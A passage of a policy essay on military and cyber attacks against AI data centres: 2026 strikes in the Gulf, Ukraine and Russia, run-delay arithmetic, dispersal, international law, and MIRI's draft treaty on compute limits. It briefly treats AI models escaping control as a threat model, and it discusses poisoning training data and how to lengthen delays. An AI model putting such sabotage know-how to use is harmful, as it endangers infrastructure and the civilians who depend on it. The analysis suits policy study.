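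Amazon explained that the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and was more than its redundancy could withstand. A backup checkpoint in a neighbouring zone might be lost along with the original, so a cautious AI developer would keep one in another country.

Russia began a campaign against Ukrainian data centres in September. It acknowledged attacking two in Kyiv on 23 September, New-Telco and United DC, and alleged that they served the defence ministry and security agencies. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's latest target* reports that nobody could independently verify this and that about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv had internet problems. Tom's Hardware reports that a drone that hit a data centre in a Kyiv business district killed four people in the area.

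The attacks did not cut Ukraine off from the internet. Oleksandr Fedienko, who chairs a cybersecurity subcommittee in Ukraine's parliament, said they had not affected military or government communications. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, also thought a full shutdown unlikely, according to the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel. The hosting company MiroHost lost its data centre in Kyiv, but 90% to 95% of its customers noticed nothing because they used equipment abroad. The company had already reserved enough capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, according to Scientific American.

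In early October Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, at Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. Russians had trouble with email, payments, navigation and food delivery. The Armenian website Mitk.am reported that two of the three data centres were still offline in mid-October. Oleg Shakirov, a cyber-policy researcher, told the website that nobody really knew the extent of the damage, but that sanctions and high demand would make the equipment difficult to replace. Ukraine then attacked an unfinished data centre belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. A senior manager said the attack would not affect operations.

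Ukraine hit the sites that housed Yandex's three supercomputers, according to Connor Martin's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (Council on Foreign Relations). The supercomputers use Nvidia A100s, an older American chip that Russia cannot easily replace. Martin expects the strikes to set back Russian AI but to have almost no effect on the global race, because Russia is already years behind.

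None of these attacks tested what would happen if a state interrupted a frontier training run, since no such run is known to have been under way at any of the sites. Yandex announced its three supercomputers in 2021, with about 3,800 A100s in total. At 40% of peak speed, together they would need about eight months for a 10^25 FLOP run and nearly seven years for a 10^26 FLOP run.

The attackers also had other aims. Iran said it was hitting data centres that supported enemy forces, but Georgia Tech suggests that it may have wanted to unsettle the world economy and draw attention. Ukraine was retaliating. Nobody had announced a red line about AI, so the attacks cannot show whether a threat would have restrained a developer, or whether the developer would have moved its run elsewhere. They do provide evidence about repair times, since Amazon's sites were out of action for more than six times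 as long as a 29-day run.

### What the loss of one site would cost

The delay after an attack depends on whether a copy of the weights survives and how soon the owner can find other chips. Suppose a run normally takes T days and an attack destroys the site on day t. The last surviving checkpoint contains c days of work. The owner needs r days to get another cluster ready, and the new cluster has v times the speed of the old one. Then

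delay = r + (T − c)/v − (T − t)

For example, a 29-day run on 100,000 chips might be attacked on day 20. If a copy from day 19 survives and the owner can prepare an equally large cluster in a week, the run then has ten days of work left instead of nine, so the delay is 7 + 10 − 9 = 8 days. The next table gives the other cases, with c set to zero where no copy survives.

| Chips available after the attack | Delay if a copy survives | Delay if no copy survives |
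|---|---|---|
| Equal cluster, ready in a week | 8 days | 27 days |
| Cluster a fifth as large, ready in a week | 48 days | 143 days |
| None, but the owner rebuilds in 4 months | 121 days | 140 days |
| None, and the owner needs 18 months to rebuild | 541 days | 560 days |

Losing the weights matters most to an owner that has other chips. An owner without other chips must wait so long for a new site that repeating 19 days of training adds little to the delay. To cause a long delay, an attacker therefore has to destroy the owner's other clusters or keep it from buying replacement chips.

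Four months is close to the fastest anyone has built such a site. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI set up 100,000 Nvidia chips in an existing factory building in Memphis in 122 days, with Nvidia's full cooperation. Amazon's experience in the Gulf suggests that rebuilding in a war zone takes much longer, although it may have felt less urgency once most customers had moved.

If the owner saves a copy of the model every day and has an equal cluster in reserve, an attack delays the run by eight days whether it comes on day 2 or day 28. Without copies, the delay rises from nine days for an attack on day 2 to 35 days for one on day 28, so an attacker could gain almost four weeks by waiting. But if the attacker waits two more days, the run will have finished, and the owner may already have sent the model elsewhere.

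An owner that has to wait for a new site also benefits from better algorithms in the meantime. The computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about 15 in 18 months, according to the central estimate by Ho and colleagues. The owner could then complete the equivalent of the original run in 29 days on about 7,000 chips, without rebuilding the whole site. This helps less if the owner wants to outdo its rivals, because they have the better algorithms too.

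The United States and China have many sites, so an attacker would have to destroy a large part of the country's chips. Suppose a country's stock triples every year, as the world's did in 2025, and the planned deliveries continue after an attack. If the attack destroys a share x of the stock, the country regains its old total after

ln(1 + x) / ln 3 years

A country would take a little over four months to recover from losing half its chips, and seven months to recover from losing 90%. These figures leave out the new buildings it would need for the replacement chips, so recovery would probably be slower. If suppliers also cut off deliveries, recovery might take years. Strikes and embargoes therefore work better together, at least against a country that cannot make enough chips of its own.

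A government could also respond to an attack by giving its leading developer other users' chips. If the attack destroyed half of the country's computing power and the developer received 80% of what was left, it would have 40% of the original total. A developer that had used 25% before the attack would therefore end up with more computing power, though the rest of the economy would suffer.

### Hardening, burial and dispersal

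Data centres are hard to protect because they are large, fixed in place and full of interdependent systems. Martin writes that they have averaged about 100,000 square feet. The Stargate campus planned in the United Arab Emirates was originally meant to cover ten square miles. Iran has threatened it by name, and the Emirates are considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant facilities, according to The Times of Israel.

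Data centre owners can take some cheap precautions. An analyst at the Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, told Scientific American that owners could put screens around generators and ventilation equipment and hang nets to obstruct aerial reconnaissance. Radar, cameras and radio sensors can detect approaching drones, but private companies usually may not jam or shoot them down without official permission. Such measures might help against small drones, but iDNES.cz's *Datová centra pod íránskou palbou* notes that data centres are basically huge warehouses of expensive equipment and that little can be done to make them bomb-proof. It also reports that insurers have become reluctant to cover some of the risks.

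Burying a data centre would offer better protection, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubt it is practical, given the cost and delay. A buried site would still need power lines and a way to remove its heat, about 750 megawatts for a site as large as Project Rainier. Centrifuge halls need far less power, which is one reason Iran could put some of them under a mountain.

For a developer that wants to beat its rivals, the delay may be a bigger problem than the cost. If it kept its chips in storage for a year while workers dug the tunnels, its rivals' computing power could triple in that time. A project that only has to reach a fixed level of capability would be harmed less by the delay. But tunnelling on this scale would be visible, and a rival might attack before the bunker was ready.

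Dispersal looks more promising. Suppose a developer spreads 100,000 chips over ten sites, each of which keeps the latest checkpoint, and the slower connections between sites lengthen the run from 29 days to 36. If an attack destroys one site on day 20 and the others carry on, the run finishes about three days later than planned. If it destroys five sites, the delay is about 18 days. In exchange for this protection, the run takes a week longer even if nobody attacks.

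These figures assume that the surviving sites can keep working together, which depends on the connections between them. Dispersal is also expensive. Anatolii Frolenkov, who represents an internet exchange in Ukraine, told The Kyiv Independent that many providers there lacked backup equipment because of the cost. An AI company that already serves customers from many large sites would spend less to prepare.

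Mazarr would welcome such protection, but a rival that relied on MAIM might strike before the developer had finished moving its chips.

### What CNAS proposed

In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, discussed American attacks on Chinese data centres in the CNAS study *Superpowers and AGI*. CNAS formally recommended a scenario exercise to work out when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. The study's eight other recommendations include better tracking of progress towards AGI and diplomatic channels with China. Press coverage made the discussion of attacks sound more like a plan than it was. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reported that Stokes had suggested bombing the data centres.

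Stokes assumes, for the sake of the analysis, that AGI is close or already exists, but he declines to predict whether it will emerge. TechRadar also wrote, incorrectly, that his study suggests AGI is inevitable.

But Stokes himself does discuss attacks. In passages that TechRadar quotes, he considers sabotaging the leading state's AGI systems through physical infiltration or hacking, and thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He puts missiles and bombs last and calls them the most dangerous option.

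Stokes also wants the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first. Theft would not stop a run, but it might reduce China's advantage without destroying anything. A government that mainly feared domination might then see no reason to attack. Theft would not reassure a government that feared losing control of AI.

RAND already runs similar exercises, in which participants play the senior officials of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to an acute crisis caused by advances in AI. An exercise like the one Stokes proposes would not commit the government to an attack, and might convince officials that attacking was a bad idea. It could also reveal practical problems, such as how little time officials would have to check the evidence.

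### The Chinese reaction

Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party's *People's Daily*, called talk of armed attacks on civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It pointed out that China and the United States are both nuclear powers and that Stokes himself had acknowledged the danger of military escalation. It also feared that the idea could enter American policy, because people move between CNAS and the government.

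The Chinese news site Guancha called the proposal "extremely reckless" in a headline. Guancha objected that the proposal used a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking Chinese civilian infrastructure, and could turn competition over technology into war.

Global Times exaggerated when it treated Stokes's discussion of strikes as advocacy. Its broader objection is more persuasive. If one state may call another's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat and attack them, other states may do the same. Chinese leaders could use Stokes's reasoning to justify an attack on American data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this symmetry, because MAIM assumes that each country could sabotage the other.

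These articles suggest that Beijing might see even a limited strike as an attack on the country rather than an attempt to enforce a rule about AI, though they are not official statements of what China would do after an attack.

### Retaliation after a strike

In 2026, attacks on data centres led to more attacks on data centres. Ukraine hit Yandex within three weeks of the September strikes on Kyiv, and a senior official told reporters that Ukraine wanted to show Russia it could attack data centres too. The United States responded similarly to Iran. But these countries were already at war, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether a peacetime strike would start a war.

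If the United States and China destroyed equal numbers of each other's chips, China would lose a larger share of its stock. Koopmanschap and Barten put that stock at about 1.12 million frontier chips, while the five largest American owners have very roughly ten million. If each side lost 500,000, China would lose about 45% of its chips and the American companies about 5% of theirs. China would therefore have good reason to retaliate in some other way. It could blockade Taiwan, whose factories make nearly all the advanced processors in American data centres, or attack American power grids and military bases.

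Large countries such as the United States and China have most of their data centres within their own borders. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, this gives the sites some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks. An attacker would have to fire at the territory of a nuclear power. A data centre in a third country lacks that protection, and an attack on it could cause deaths and damage in the host country even if that country had no part in the project, much as Iran's attacks on Amazon's sites did in Bahrain and the Emirates.

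A strike on a nuclear power could also escalate by mistake. While missiles are in flight, the defender may not know whether they carry nuclear warheads, or whether they will hit a data centre or a military command post. The attacker could explain its intentions beforehand, but this would give the owner time to copy the weights and move the run.

An attack would probably also achieve least against the countries most able to retaliate. A great power with a spare cluster and a recent checkpoint might lose only eight days, whereas a smaller state with one large data centre and no way to replace its chips could lose a year or more.

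## What international law allows

A state that bombed a data centre to stop an unsanctioned training run would be subject to two bodies of law. One governs whether a state may use force against another. The other, the law of armed conflict, governs what its forces may attack once fighting has begun. It binds aggressor and victim equally, so a state defending itself can commit war crimes even if the aggressor attacks only lawful targets.

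### When a state may use force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence". The American law scholars Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list three exceptions in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*: consent by the affected state, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence.

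The ban on threats of force limits how governments can lawfully deter training runs. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice reasoned that if a use of force would be unlawful, a declared readiness to use it is unlawful too. A government therefore could not lawfully announce that it would bomb any data centre that crossed its red line, unless the bombing itself would be lawful. The rule does not cover threats of espionage or mild sabotage, because neither counts as force.

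Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The defending state must report its actions to the Security Council immediately, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that the state bears the burden of justifying them. Any force it uses must also be necessary and proportionate.

The usual test of necessity comes from a dispute that predates the UN Charter. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

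Lawyers disagree about how much of this test survived the Charter. Some read Article 51 literally and require an attack to have begun. The United States and several other countries also accept anticipatory self-defence against an imminent attack. Very few countries accept preventive self-defence against a danger that may arise later. According to Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026), even the US government has never adopted that theory, although President George W. Bush's 2002 security strategy came close.

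The meaning of "imminent" is also disputed. In a round table with Daniele, Hammouri and colleagues, the legal scholar Maryam Jamshidi keeps Webster's requirement that the need for self-defence leave no moment for deliberation. Middle East Eye describes a looser standard, which requires clear evidence that the other state intends to strike and a narrow window in which the defender can still act.

### A run that has harmed nobody

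A training run meets neither version. It uses no force, and its owner may not have decided what to do with the finished model. Corn and Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. Even possessing the finished model would probably not be enough, since the International Court of Justice declined to treat the mere possession of nuclear weapons as an unlawful threat.

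The law fits even less well if other states fear that the developer will lose control of its model. Losing control could be worse than most wars, but the developer would have made a mistake rather than decided to attack anyone. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, criticises the law on military force more generally for focusing on the start and conduct of wars and neglecting how states develop military technology in peacetime.

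The Security Council has more freedom because Chapter VII of the Charter lets it act against a "threat to the peace". *Internet Attacks*, a paper on computer network attacks, notes that this threshold is lower than the one for self-defence. The Council could order a state to halt a run, impose sanctions and finally authorise force, all before the run had harmed anyone. This requires nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States and China could veto action against themselves, but the Council could plausibly act against an isolated small state.

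### Osirak as a precedent

In June 1981, twelve days after Israel's preventive strike on the Osirak reactor, the UN Security Council condemned the raid in *Resolution 487* (1981) as a "clear violation" of the Charter. It told Israel to refrain from such attacks or threats of them, and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. The Council's voting record shows that all 15 members voted in favour, including the United States, Israel's ally.

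According to Just Security, the United States said there was no evidence that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and that the capacity to destroy another state was not in itself "a sufficient basis for the defensive use of force". This reasoning applies closely to a frontier training run, which would give its owner at most such a capacity.

The resolution has limits as a precedent. It imposed no sanctions on Israel, and it relied partly on Iraq's membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's satisfaction with its inspections there. A government that trained a model in secret and turned inspectors away would get less sympathy, although Article 2(4) would still protect it.

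### How states and lawyers judged the strikes on Iran

After the strikes on Iran in June 2025, Israel and the United States sent the Security Council letters claiming self-defence. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) rejects both claims, and scholars signed a petition on Völkerrechtsblog that called Israel's campaign an act of aggression. A minority were more sympathetic. Michael Schmitt, a prominent American authority on the law of war, was open to treating Israel's operation as lawful anticipatory self-defence. The Israeli scholars Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen thought the nuclear threat was not imminent, but that Israel was already defending itself against Iran and the armed groups Iran supported.

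Shany and Cohen report in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) that a broad consensus of international lawyers considered the larger war, which began in February 2026, illegal. Schmitt agreed this time, and Shany and Cohen found the war harder to justify than the first campaign, because that campaign had set Iran's nuclear programme back.

Shany and Cohen report that President Trump claimed Iran was going to attack first, but his administration's fullest legal defence of the war did not rely on an imminent attack. In *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), the U.S. State Department's legal adviser argued that the United States and Israel needed no new justification because they were still fighting an older conflict with Iran. Just Security replies that being in an armed conflict does not show who had the right to start using force. It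 also points out that Trump had declared the 2025 war officially over.

Governments were much milder in their criticism than the lawyers. Canada and Australia supported the American action on the first day. Britain, France and Germany said only that they had not taken part, according to Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026). Belgium's foreign minister said the operation broke the rules but was justified for global security. Spain, and later Italy, called it unlawful, and China and Russia condemned it. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, condemned both the strikes and Iran's attacks on its neighbours, L'Orient Today reported.

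A state that bombed a data centre might therefore face less diplomatic trouble than Israel did in 1981, particularly if the owner was unpopular. But it would have a weaker legal case than the United States and Israel had against Iran. Iran had fired missiles at Israel and supplied weapons to groups that attacked both countries, and the official justifications relied heavily on that history. The United States and China have no such history of attacks on each other, so a preventive strike by either would have to rest almost entirely on a wider definition of imminence.

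### Should "imminent" cover irreversible threats?

The State Department argues for a wider definition in its statement on Iran, though it did not rely on one. It says a state cannot be expected to wait until a hostile government has a nuclear missile ready to launch, because self-defence would then be futile. In its view, lawyers should consider how destructive the weapon is, how the other state has behaved, whether the programme is secret and whether there will be another chance to stop it.

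This argument suits a training run in one respect. An owner can copy a finished model to another country within minutes, so the last good chance to stop it may come before the run ends. If a veto also blocks the Security Council, the strict rule requires a state to accept a danger it believes will destroy it. Shany and Cohen think such situations may revive the nineteenth-century "right of self-preservation", under which a state's survival came before its other legal duties. If states ignore the strict rule whenever their survival seems at stake, it may restrain them less than a more permissive rule with demanding conditions.

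The first objection concerns intention. Middle East Eye's definition of imminence requires both a closing window for action and evidence of a planned attack, while the wider definition relies mostly on the closing window. Every training run has such a window. If fear of the result were enough to justify an attack, the United States and China could each claim a right to bomb the other's data centres.

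No one knows which training run, if any, would be irreversible. A government can be fairly sure what a nuclear warhead would do to a city, but it would have to rely on a forecast of what a model that does not yet exist would do. Shany and Cohen themselves call a revived right of self-preservation highly problematic because states could easily abuse it. *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, a reply in Just Security, rejects their suggestion that other states' silence over Iran might support a new exception.

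Under a wider definition, the attacker would still have to prove necessity by showing that negotiation, inspections and cutting off chips could not work, and that bombing could. That would be difficult against a great power that could soon resume training elsewhere. The attacker would have the strongest case against a state that had a single site and refused all inspection, when most governments agreed about the danger. But the Security Council would also be most likely to act then, which makes a new right to act alone less necessary.

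### When a data centre is a lawful target

The first missile would start an armed conflict between the two states, so the law of armed conflict would apply even if the strike violated the UN Charter. This law divides objects into military objectives, which forces may attack, and civilian objects, which they may not. A military objective must make an effective contribution to military action, and damaging or capturing it must offer the attacker a definite military advantage.

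In Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt apply this definition to Iran's drone strikes. They think a data centre qualifies if armed forces use it to process intelligence, plan operations or run AI systems. Planned military use can also count, but the attacker must be almost certain of it. A contract between the company and an army is not enough, because the building itself has to serve the military.

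Having trained a military model in the past does not make a data center a lawful target either. The Intercept gave the example of Amazon's Indiana site, where Anthropic trained its Claude models. American forces reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard, told The Intercept that the site might be a lawful target if it was still training the model for military operations at the time of the strike, for example by improving how it classified objects.

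| What the site is doing | Likely status in an armed conflict |
|---|---|
| Training or running a model that enemy forces use | Military objective |
| Serving both soldiers and civilians | Military objective, though lawyers disagree about civilian losses |
| Civilian work, after training a military model in the past | Civilian |
| Training a general model with no firm military use | Civilian |

Most unsanctioned training runs would probably fall in the last row. A model that might escape its developer's control is dangerous, but it does not contribute to military action. A training run aimed at dominance looks more military, but the attacker would need evidence of actual plans to use the model in war. The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt must treat the site as civilian. Iranian state television said that Iran had attacked Amazon's sites to identify their role in supporting enemy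 forces. Klonowska and Schmitt answer that an attacker must establish that role before it strikes. If only 9% of a monitoring system's alarms were correct, an alarm would not be enough evidence.

### Where the lawyers disagree

Many data centres are "dual-use", meaning they serve both military and civilian customers. Even if such a site is a military objective, the rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker must also take all feasible precautions to reduce that harm.

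The United States and Israel hold that when a building cannot be divided, the whole building is a military objective, so the loss of civilian servers inside does not count. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts that loss and holds that an attacker would also have to consider a narrower method, such as a cyberattack on the military servers alone.

Moffett and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, are stricter than Klonowska and Schmitt. They consider attacks on data centres generally prohibited, because a bomb cannot separate military from civilian data on the same machines and so may be indiscriminate. They call Iran's strikes likely war crimes. Klonowska and Schmitt say that nobody can judge the strikes definitively without knowing what the sites were doing, though the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, also finds that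 the public record does not establish that the strikes were lawful. SMEX, a Beirut-based digital rights group, wants data centres excluded as targets altogether.

Klonowska and Schmitt seem closer to the law as most armed forces understand it, since factories and power stations can also become military objectives. Moffett and Travers are more persuasive about the consequences of an attack. A data centre may support hospitals or water supplies, and an outsider can rarely find out which. Klonowska and Schmitt agree that an attacker must count foreseeable deaths if these services fail, but not inconvenience, such as a customer temporarily losing access to a bank account.

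Backups weaken the attacker's legal case. If copies of military data exist elsewhere, destroying one site brings only a small advantage, which can justify only a little civilian harm. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* raises a similar problem with computing work that can move between sites. If a training run has a recent checkpoint and a spare cluster, the advantage might be only an eight-day delay.

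*Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that data-centre staff are civilians but could lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. Training a commercial model would hardly count as direct participation. States also have duties towards their own civilians, and should keep military computing away from civilian services where feasible.

### Sabotage that falls short of force

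Secret sabotage is more likely to be lawful than bombing. Corn and Jensen think that poisoning a rival's training data, so that its model learns the wrong things, is unlikely to be a use of force. The legality of a cyberattack that wrecks cooling equipment is more doubtful. Many lawyers consider Stuxnet a use of force because it destroyed centrifuges, though Corn and Jensen knew of no state that had said so.

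Below the level of force, the next obstacle is sovereignty, and governments disagree about what it protects. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, describes three groups:

- France and the African Union, which represents 55 states, treat any unauthorised access to a country's computer systems as a violation.
- Most Western states require some effect, such as physical damage, loss of function or interference with the work of government.
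- Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States avoids taking a clear position.

Stealing weights or quietly corrupting data is therefore unlawful on the French view, hard to classify on the second view, and probably lawful on the British view. Kurosaki thinks customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as binding, is moving towards the French view. This is partly a prediction, since Russia and China defend sovereignty while hackers linked to both keep breaking into foreign networks. He also shows that a government that reserves the right to interfere with foreign AI projects has little basis for calling interference with its own projects unlawful.

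The rule against intervention forbids a state to coerce another over matters the other may decide for itself, such as its technology policy. Corn and Jensen say that whether an act is coercive depends on its intended outcome. If the United States corrupted Chinese data to dictate what China did, this might be coercion, but corrupting the data only to make a model worse might not be. They conclude that carefully designed sabotage of AI development could be lawful, though they do not recommend it.

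This is a problem for MAIM because announcing a demand makes sabotage a clearer warning but also makes it look more like coercion. The sabotage that best supports a red line is therefore the hardest to defend legally.

A state can sometimes justify an otherwise unlawful act as a countermeasure, a response meant to make another state stop breaking international law. Countermeasures must be proportionate and may not involve force, and the injured state should normally first demand that the violation stop. They also require an earlier violation, and crossing a red line that a rival declared unilaterally does not count as one. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states already have an international duty to regulate AI, partly because of the right to life. If courts accepted this argument, which is not settled law, a government that let a reckless company continue might already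 be breaking the law.

A government could also plead necessity, which can excuse an unlawful act if it is the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. The other state need not have broken the law first, so the plea might apply when the fear is that humans will lose control of an AI. But the peril must still be imminent, and necessity cannot excuse aggression. A government needs no such excuse for export controls, sanctions or expelling diplomats, provided they do not breach a trade treaty or other agreement.

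### What a treaty could change

A treaty could make certain training runs illegal among its members. If a member allowed a forbidden run, the others could take countermeasures against it, including some sabotage that would otherwise violate its sovereignty. Members could also consent in advance to inspections, the seizure of chips or even armed action on their territory. The African Union's founding treaty similarly lets the Union intervene in a member state in cases of genocide or war crimes.

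| Response | The run breaks only a rival's red line | The run breaks a treaty that the host state has joined |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips | Generally lawful | Generally lawful |
| Corrupting training data | Disputed | Easier to justify as a countermeasure |
| Bombing the data centre | Unlawful without an armed attack or Council approval | Also unlawful, unless the host state has consented |

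Scher and colleagues propose a treaty whose members agree that approved "protective actions", including military ones, are not aggression. This clause would give a state a much stronger legal argument for attacking another member. That argument might still fail if the target withdrew its consent just before the attack, because lawyers disagree about whether a state can bind itself in advance to accept force.

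The same draft claims that self-defence under Article 51 may require pre-emptive action against superintelligence. If two countries signed it, that claim would not bind other states, because a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not joined. Where a treaty conflicts with the UN Charter, the Charter prevails. The main precedent that Scher and colleagues offer is Chapter VII, which gives the power to use force to the Security Council rather than to a group of concerned states.

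An earlier draft, published as *Article XII* of If Anyone Builds It, declares that developing superintelligence "anywhere on earth" would threaten every member. That could help to persuade the Security Council, especially since a treaty led by the United States and China would have the support of two of the five countries with a veto. But the declaration would not by itself entitle members to bomb a data centre in a country that had not joined. If a foreign company was running a hidden project there, their best legal course would be to persuade the host government to close the site or invite them to do it, since the owner's objection would not cancel the host's consent.

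## Agreements that define a violation and grade the response

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide ban on large AI training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce it. Some readers took this as a call to use nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to keep the taboo against using them first. He meant that the countries behind a ban should be ready to bomb a sufficiently dangerous data centre with conventional weapons, even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation.

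He accepted his critics' point that most treaties bind only the states that sign them, and that an alliance threatening to strike a non-signatory would be extraordinary. But he thought a ban that needed every country's signature would be impossible. As a precedent, he cited Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, claiming that without it Iraq might have had a nuclear bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Critics of the raid dispute this.

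Yudkowsky's best argument is that a public warning would keep a state from misjudging whether others will strike. Suppose the United States, Britain and China believed that a Russian data centre could kill everyone. Russia might expect its nuclear threat to protect the site, while the other three felt they had to strike anyway. A warning beforehand would remove that misunderstanding, even if the three were wrong about the danger. But clear warnings do not always prevent wars. Britain publicly guaranteed Poland's independence in March 1939, and Germany invaded in September. Yudkowsky also left open how governments would judge a suspected breach and what they would try before bombing, and he did not expect them to adopt the idea.

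### What counts as a breach

MIRI's Technical Governance Team supplied many of the missing details in November 2025. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains these limits and deadlines:

| Subject | Limit or deadline |
|---|---|
| New training run | Needs approval above 10^22 FLOP, prohibited above 10^24 |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Needs approval above 10^22 FLOP, prohibited above 10^23 |
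| AI chips outside a declared site | No more than 16 H100-equivalents together |
| Register of larger clusters | Within 120 days, then updated at least every 90 days |
| Moving AI chips | 14 days' notice, and approval |
| Reply to another member's concern | Acknowledgement in 36 hours, clarification in 5 days |
| Inspection of a suspected site | Access within 24 hours, at most 20 a year in each country |
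| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice |

The team would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and published the weights of many. Governments cannot recall those weights, so the lower limit for older models is an attempt to stop people from improving them much further.

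This lower limit is the easiest to break in secret. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP. This is less than the 18 days calculated earlier because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and a higher share of peak speed. At the same rate, somebody with 16 chips, which the treaty would let them keep at home, could pass the 10^23 FLOP limit for older models in about 73 days.

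A developer training between the lower and upper limits would have to submit its code, data and an estimate of the computation to the treaty's technical staff. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical staff could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. They could also allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

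Under the draft, members would treat any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. This spares inspectors from having to prove intent. But it would put a company that broke the limit to improve its translation service in the same category as one trying to build superintelligence, and members may use force against anyone in that category. The company's main protection would be a rule that any use of force must be necessary and proportionate.

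### Keeping track of the chips

Members would have 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and bring it into a declared site. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Broken chips would remain on the register until inspectors had overseen their destruction. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

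Members would normally sell AI chips to one another but not to non-members, which gives states a reason to join. The rule depends on Taiwan, which makes most of the chips but could hardly sign a treaty led by China. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, although it does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

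### From a question to an inspection

A member that suspected another of a violation would first ask for an explanation. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the member could ask the treaty's Executive Council for a "challenge inspection". The Council would begin with two members, the United States and China. Once they approved an inspection, the suspected state would have 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, other members could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. This might catch somebody removing chips, but not somebody sending the weights out over a cable.

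Twenty inspections a year might not be enough. In the earlier example, a monitoring system flagged about 22 of 1,000 data centres each month, nearly all of them innocent. If two countries had 500 sites each, inspectors who visited every flagged site would use up a year's allowance in less than two months. With a second independent check before each visit, they would make only about one inspection a month in each country, well within the limit.

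A bigger weakness is that the Council can act only by consensus. The United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own sites, a finding that it had broken the treaty, or a call for sanctions against it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it. Even so, no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

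The draft partly makes up for the veto. The two powers would keep using their own intelligence agencies, and the technical staff would have to tell both powers everything they learned. Members would also have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

### When members could use force

Except in emergencies, members would have to try milder measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, before using force. After that they could take "protective actions", which range from hacking and chip seizures to military strikes on a data centre. They would need credible evidence that somebody was working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or was about to start. The clause also covers states that never joined, although a treaty cannot take away a non-member's legal protection against attack.

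A state that took such action would have to publish its targets, its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not use the action to seize territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

A single member could decide to strike, and the Council would review the decision only afterwards. Because the Council works by consensus, the United States or China could veto a finding that its own strike was unjustified, which makes the rules against abuse nearly unenforceable against either country. The draft also doesn't define "credible evidence", so a government in a hurry might treat one alarm as enough.

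A member that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give a year's notice and either hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. The others could still take protective action against it later. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond what they found in earlier treaties, and they acknowledge that sanctions failed to stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention a stronger option, in which the United States and China would install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters. Using a switch would be far less dangerous than bombing, but the switches would be an obvious target for hackers, and either country could misuse its switch in an unrelated dispute.

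### Feasibility, abuse and cost

It is unclear whether anyone would sign such an agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to do so in 2025, but expect leaders to act once they understand the risk. This is only a hope, since leaders might understand the risk and still prefer to race.

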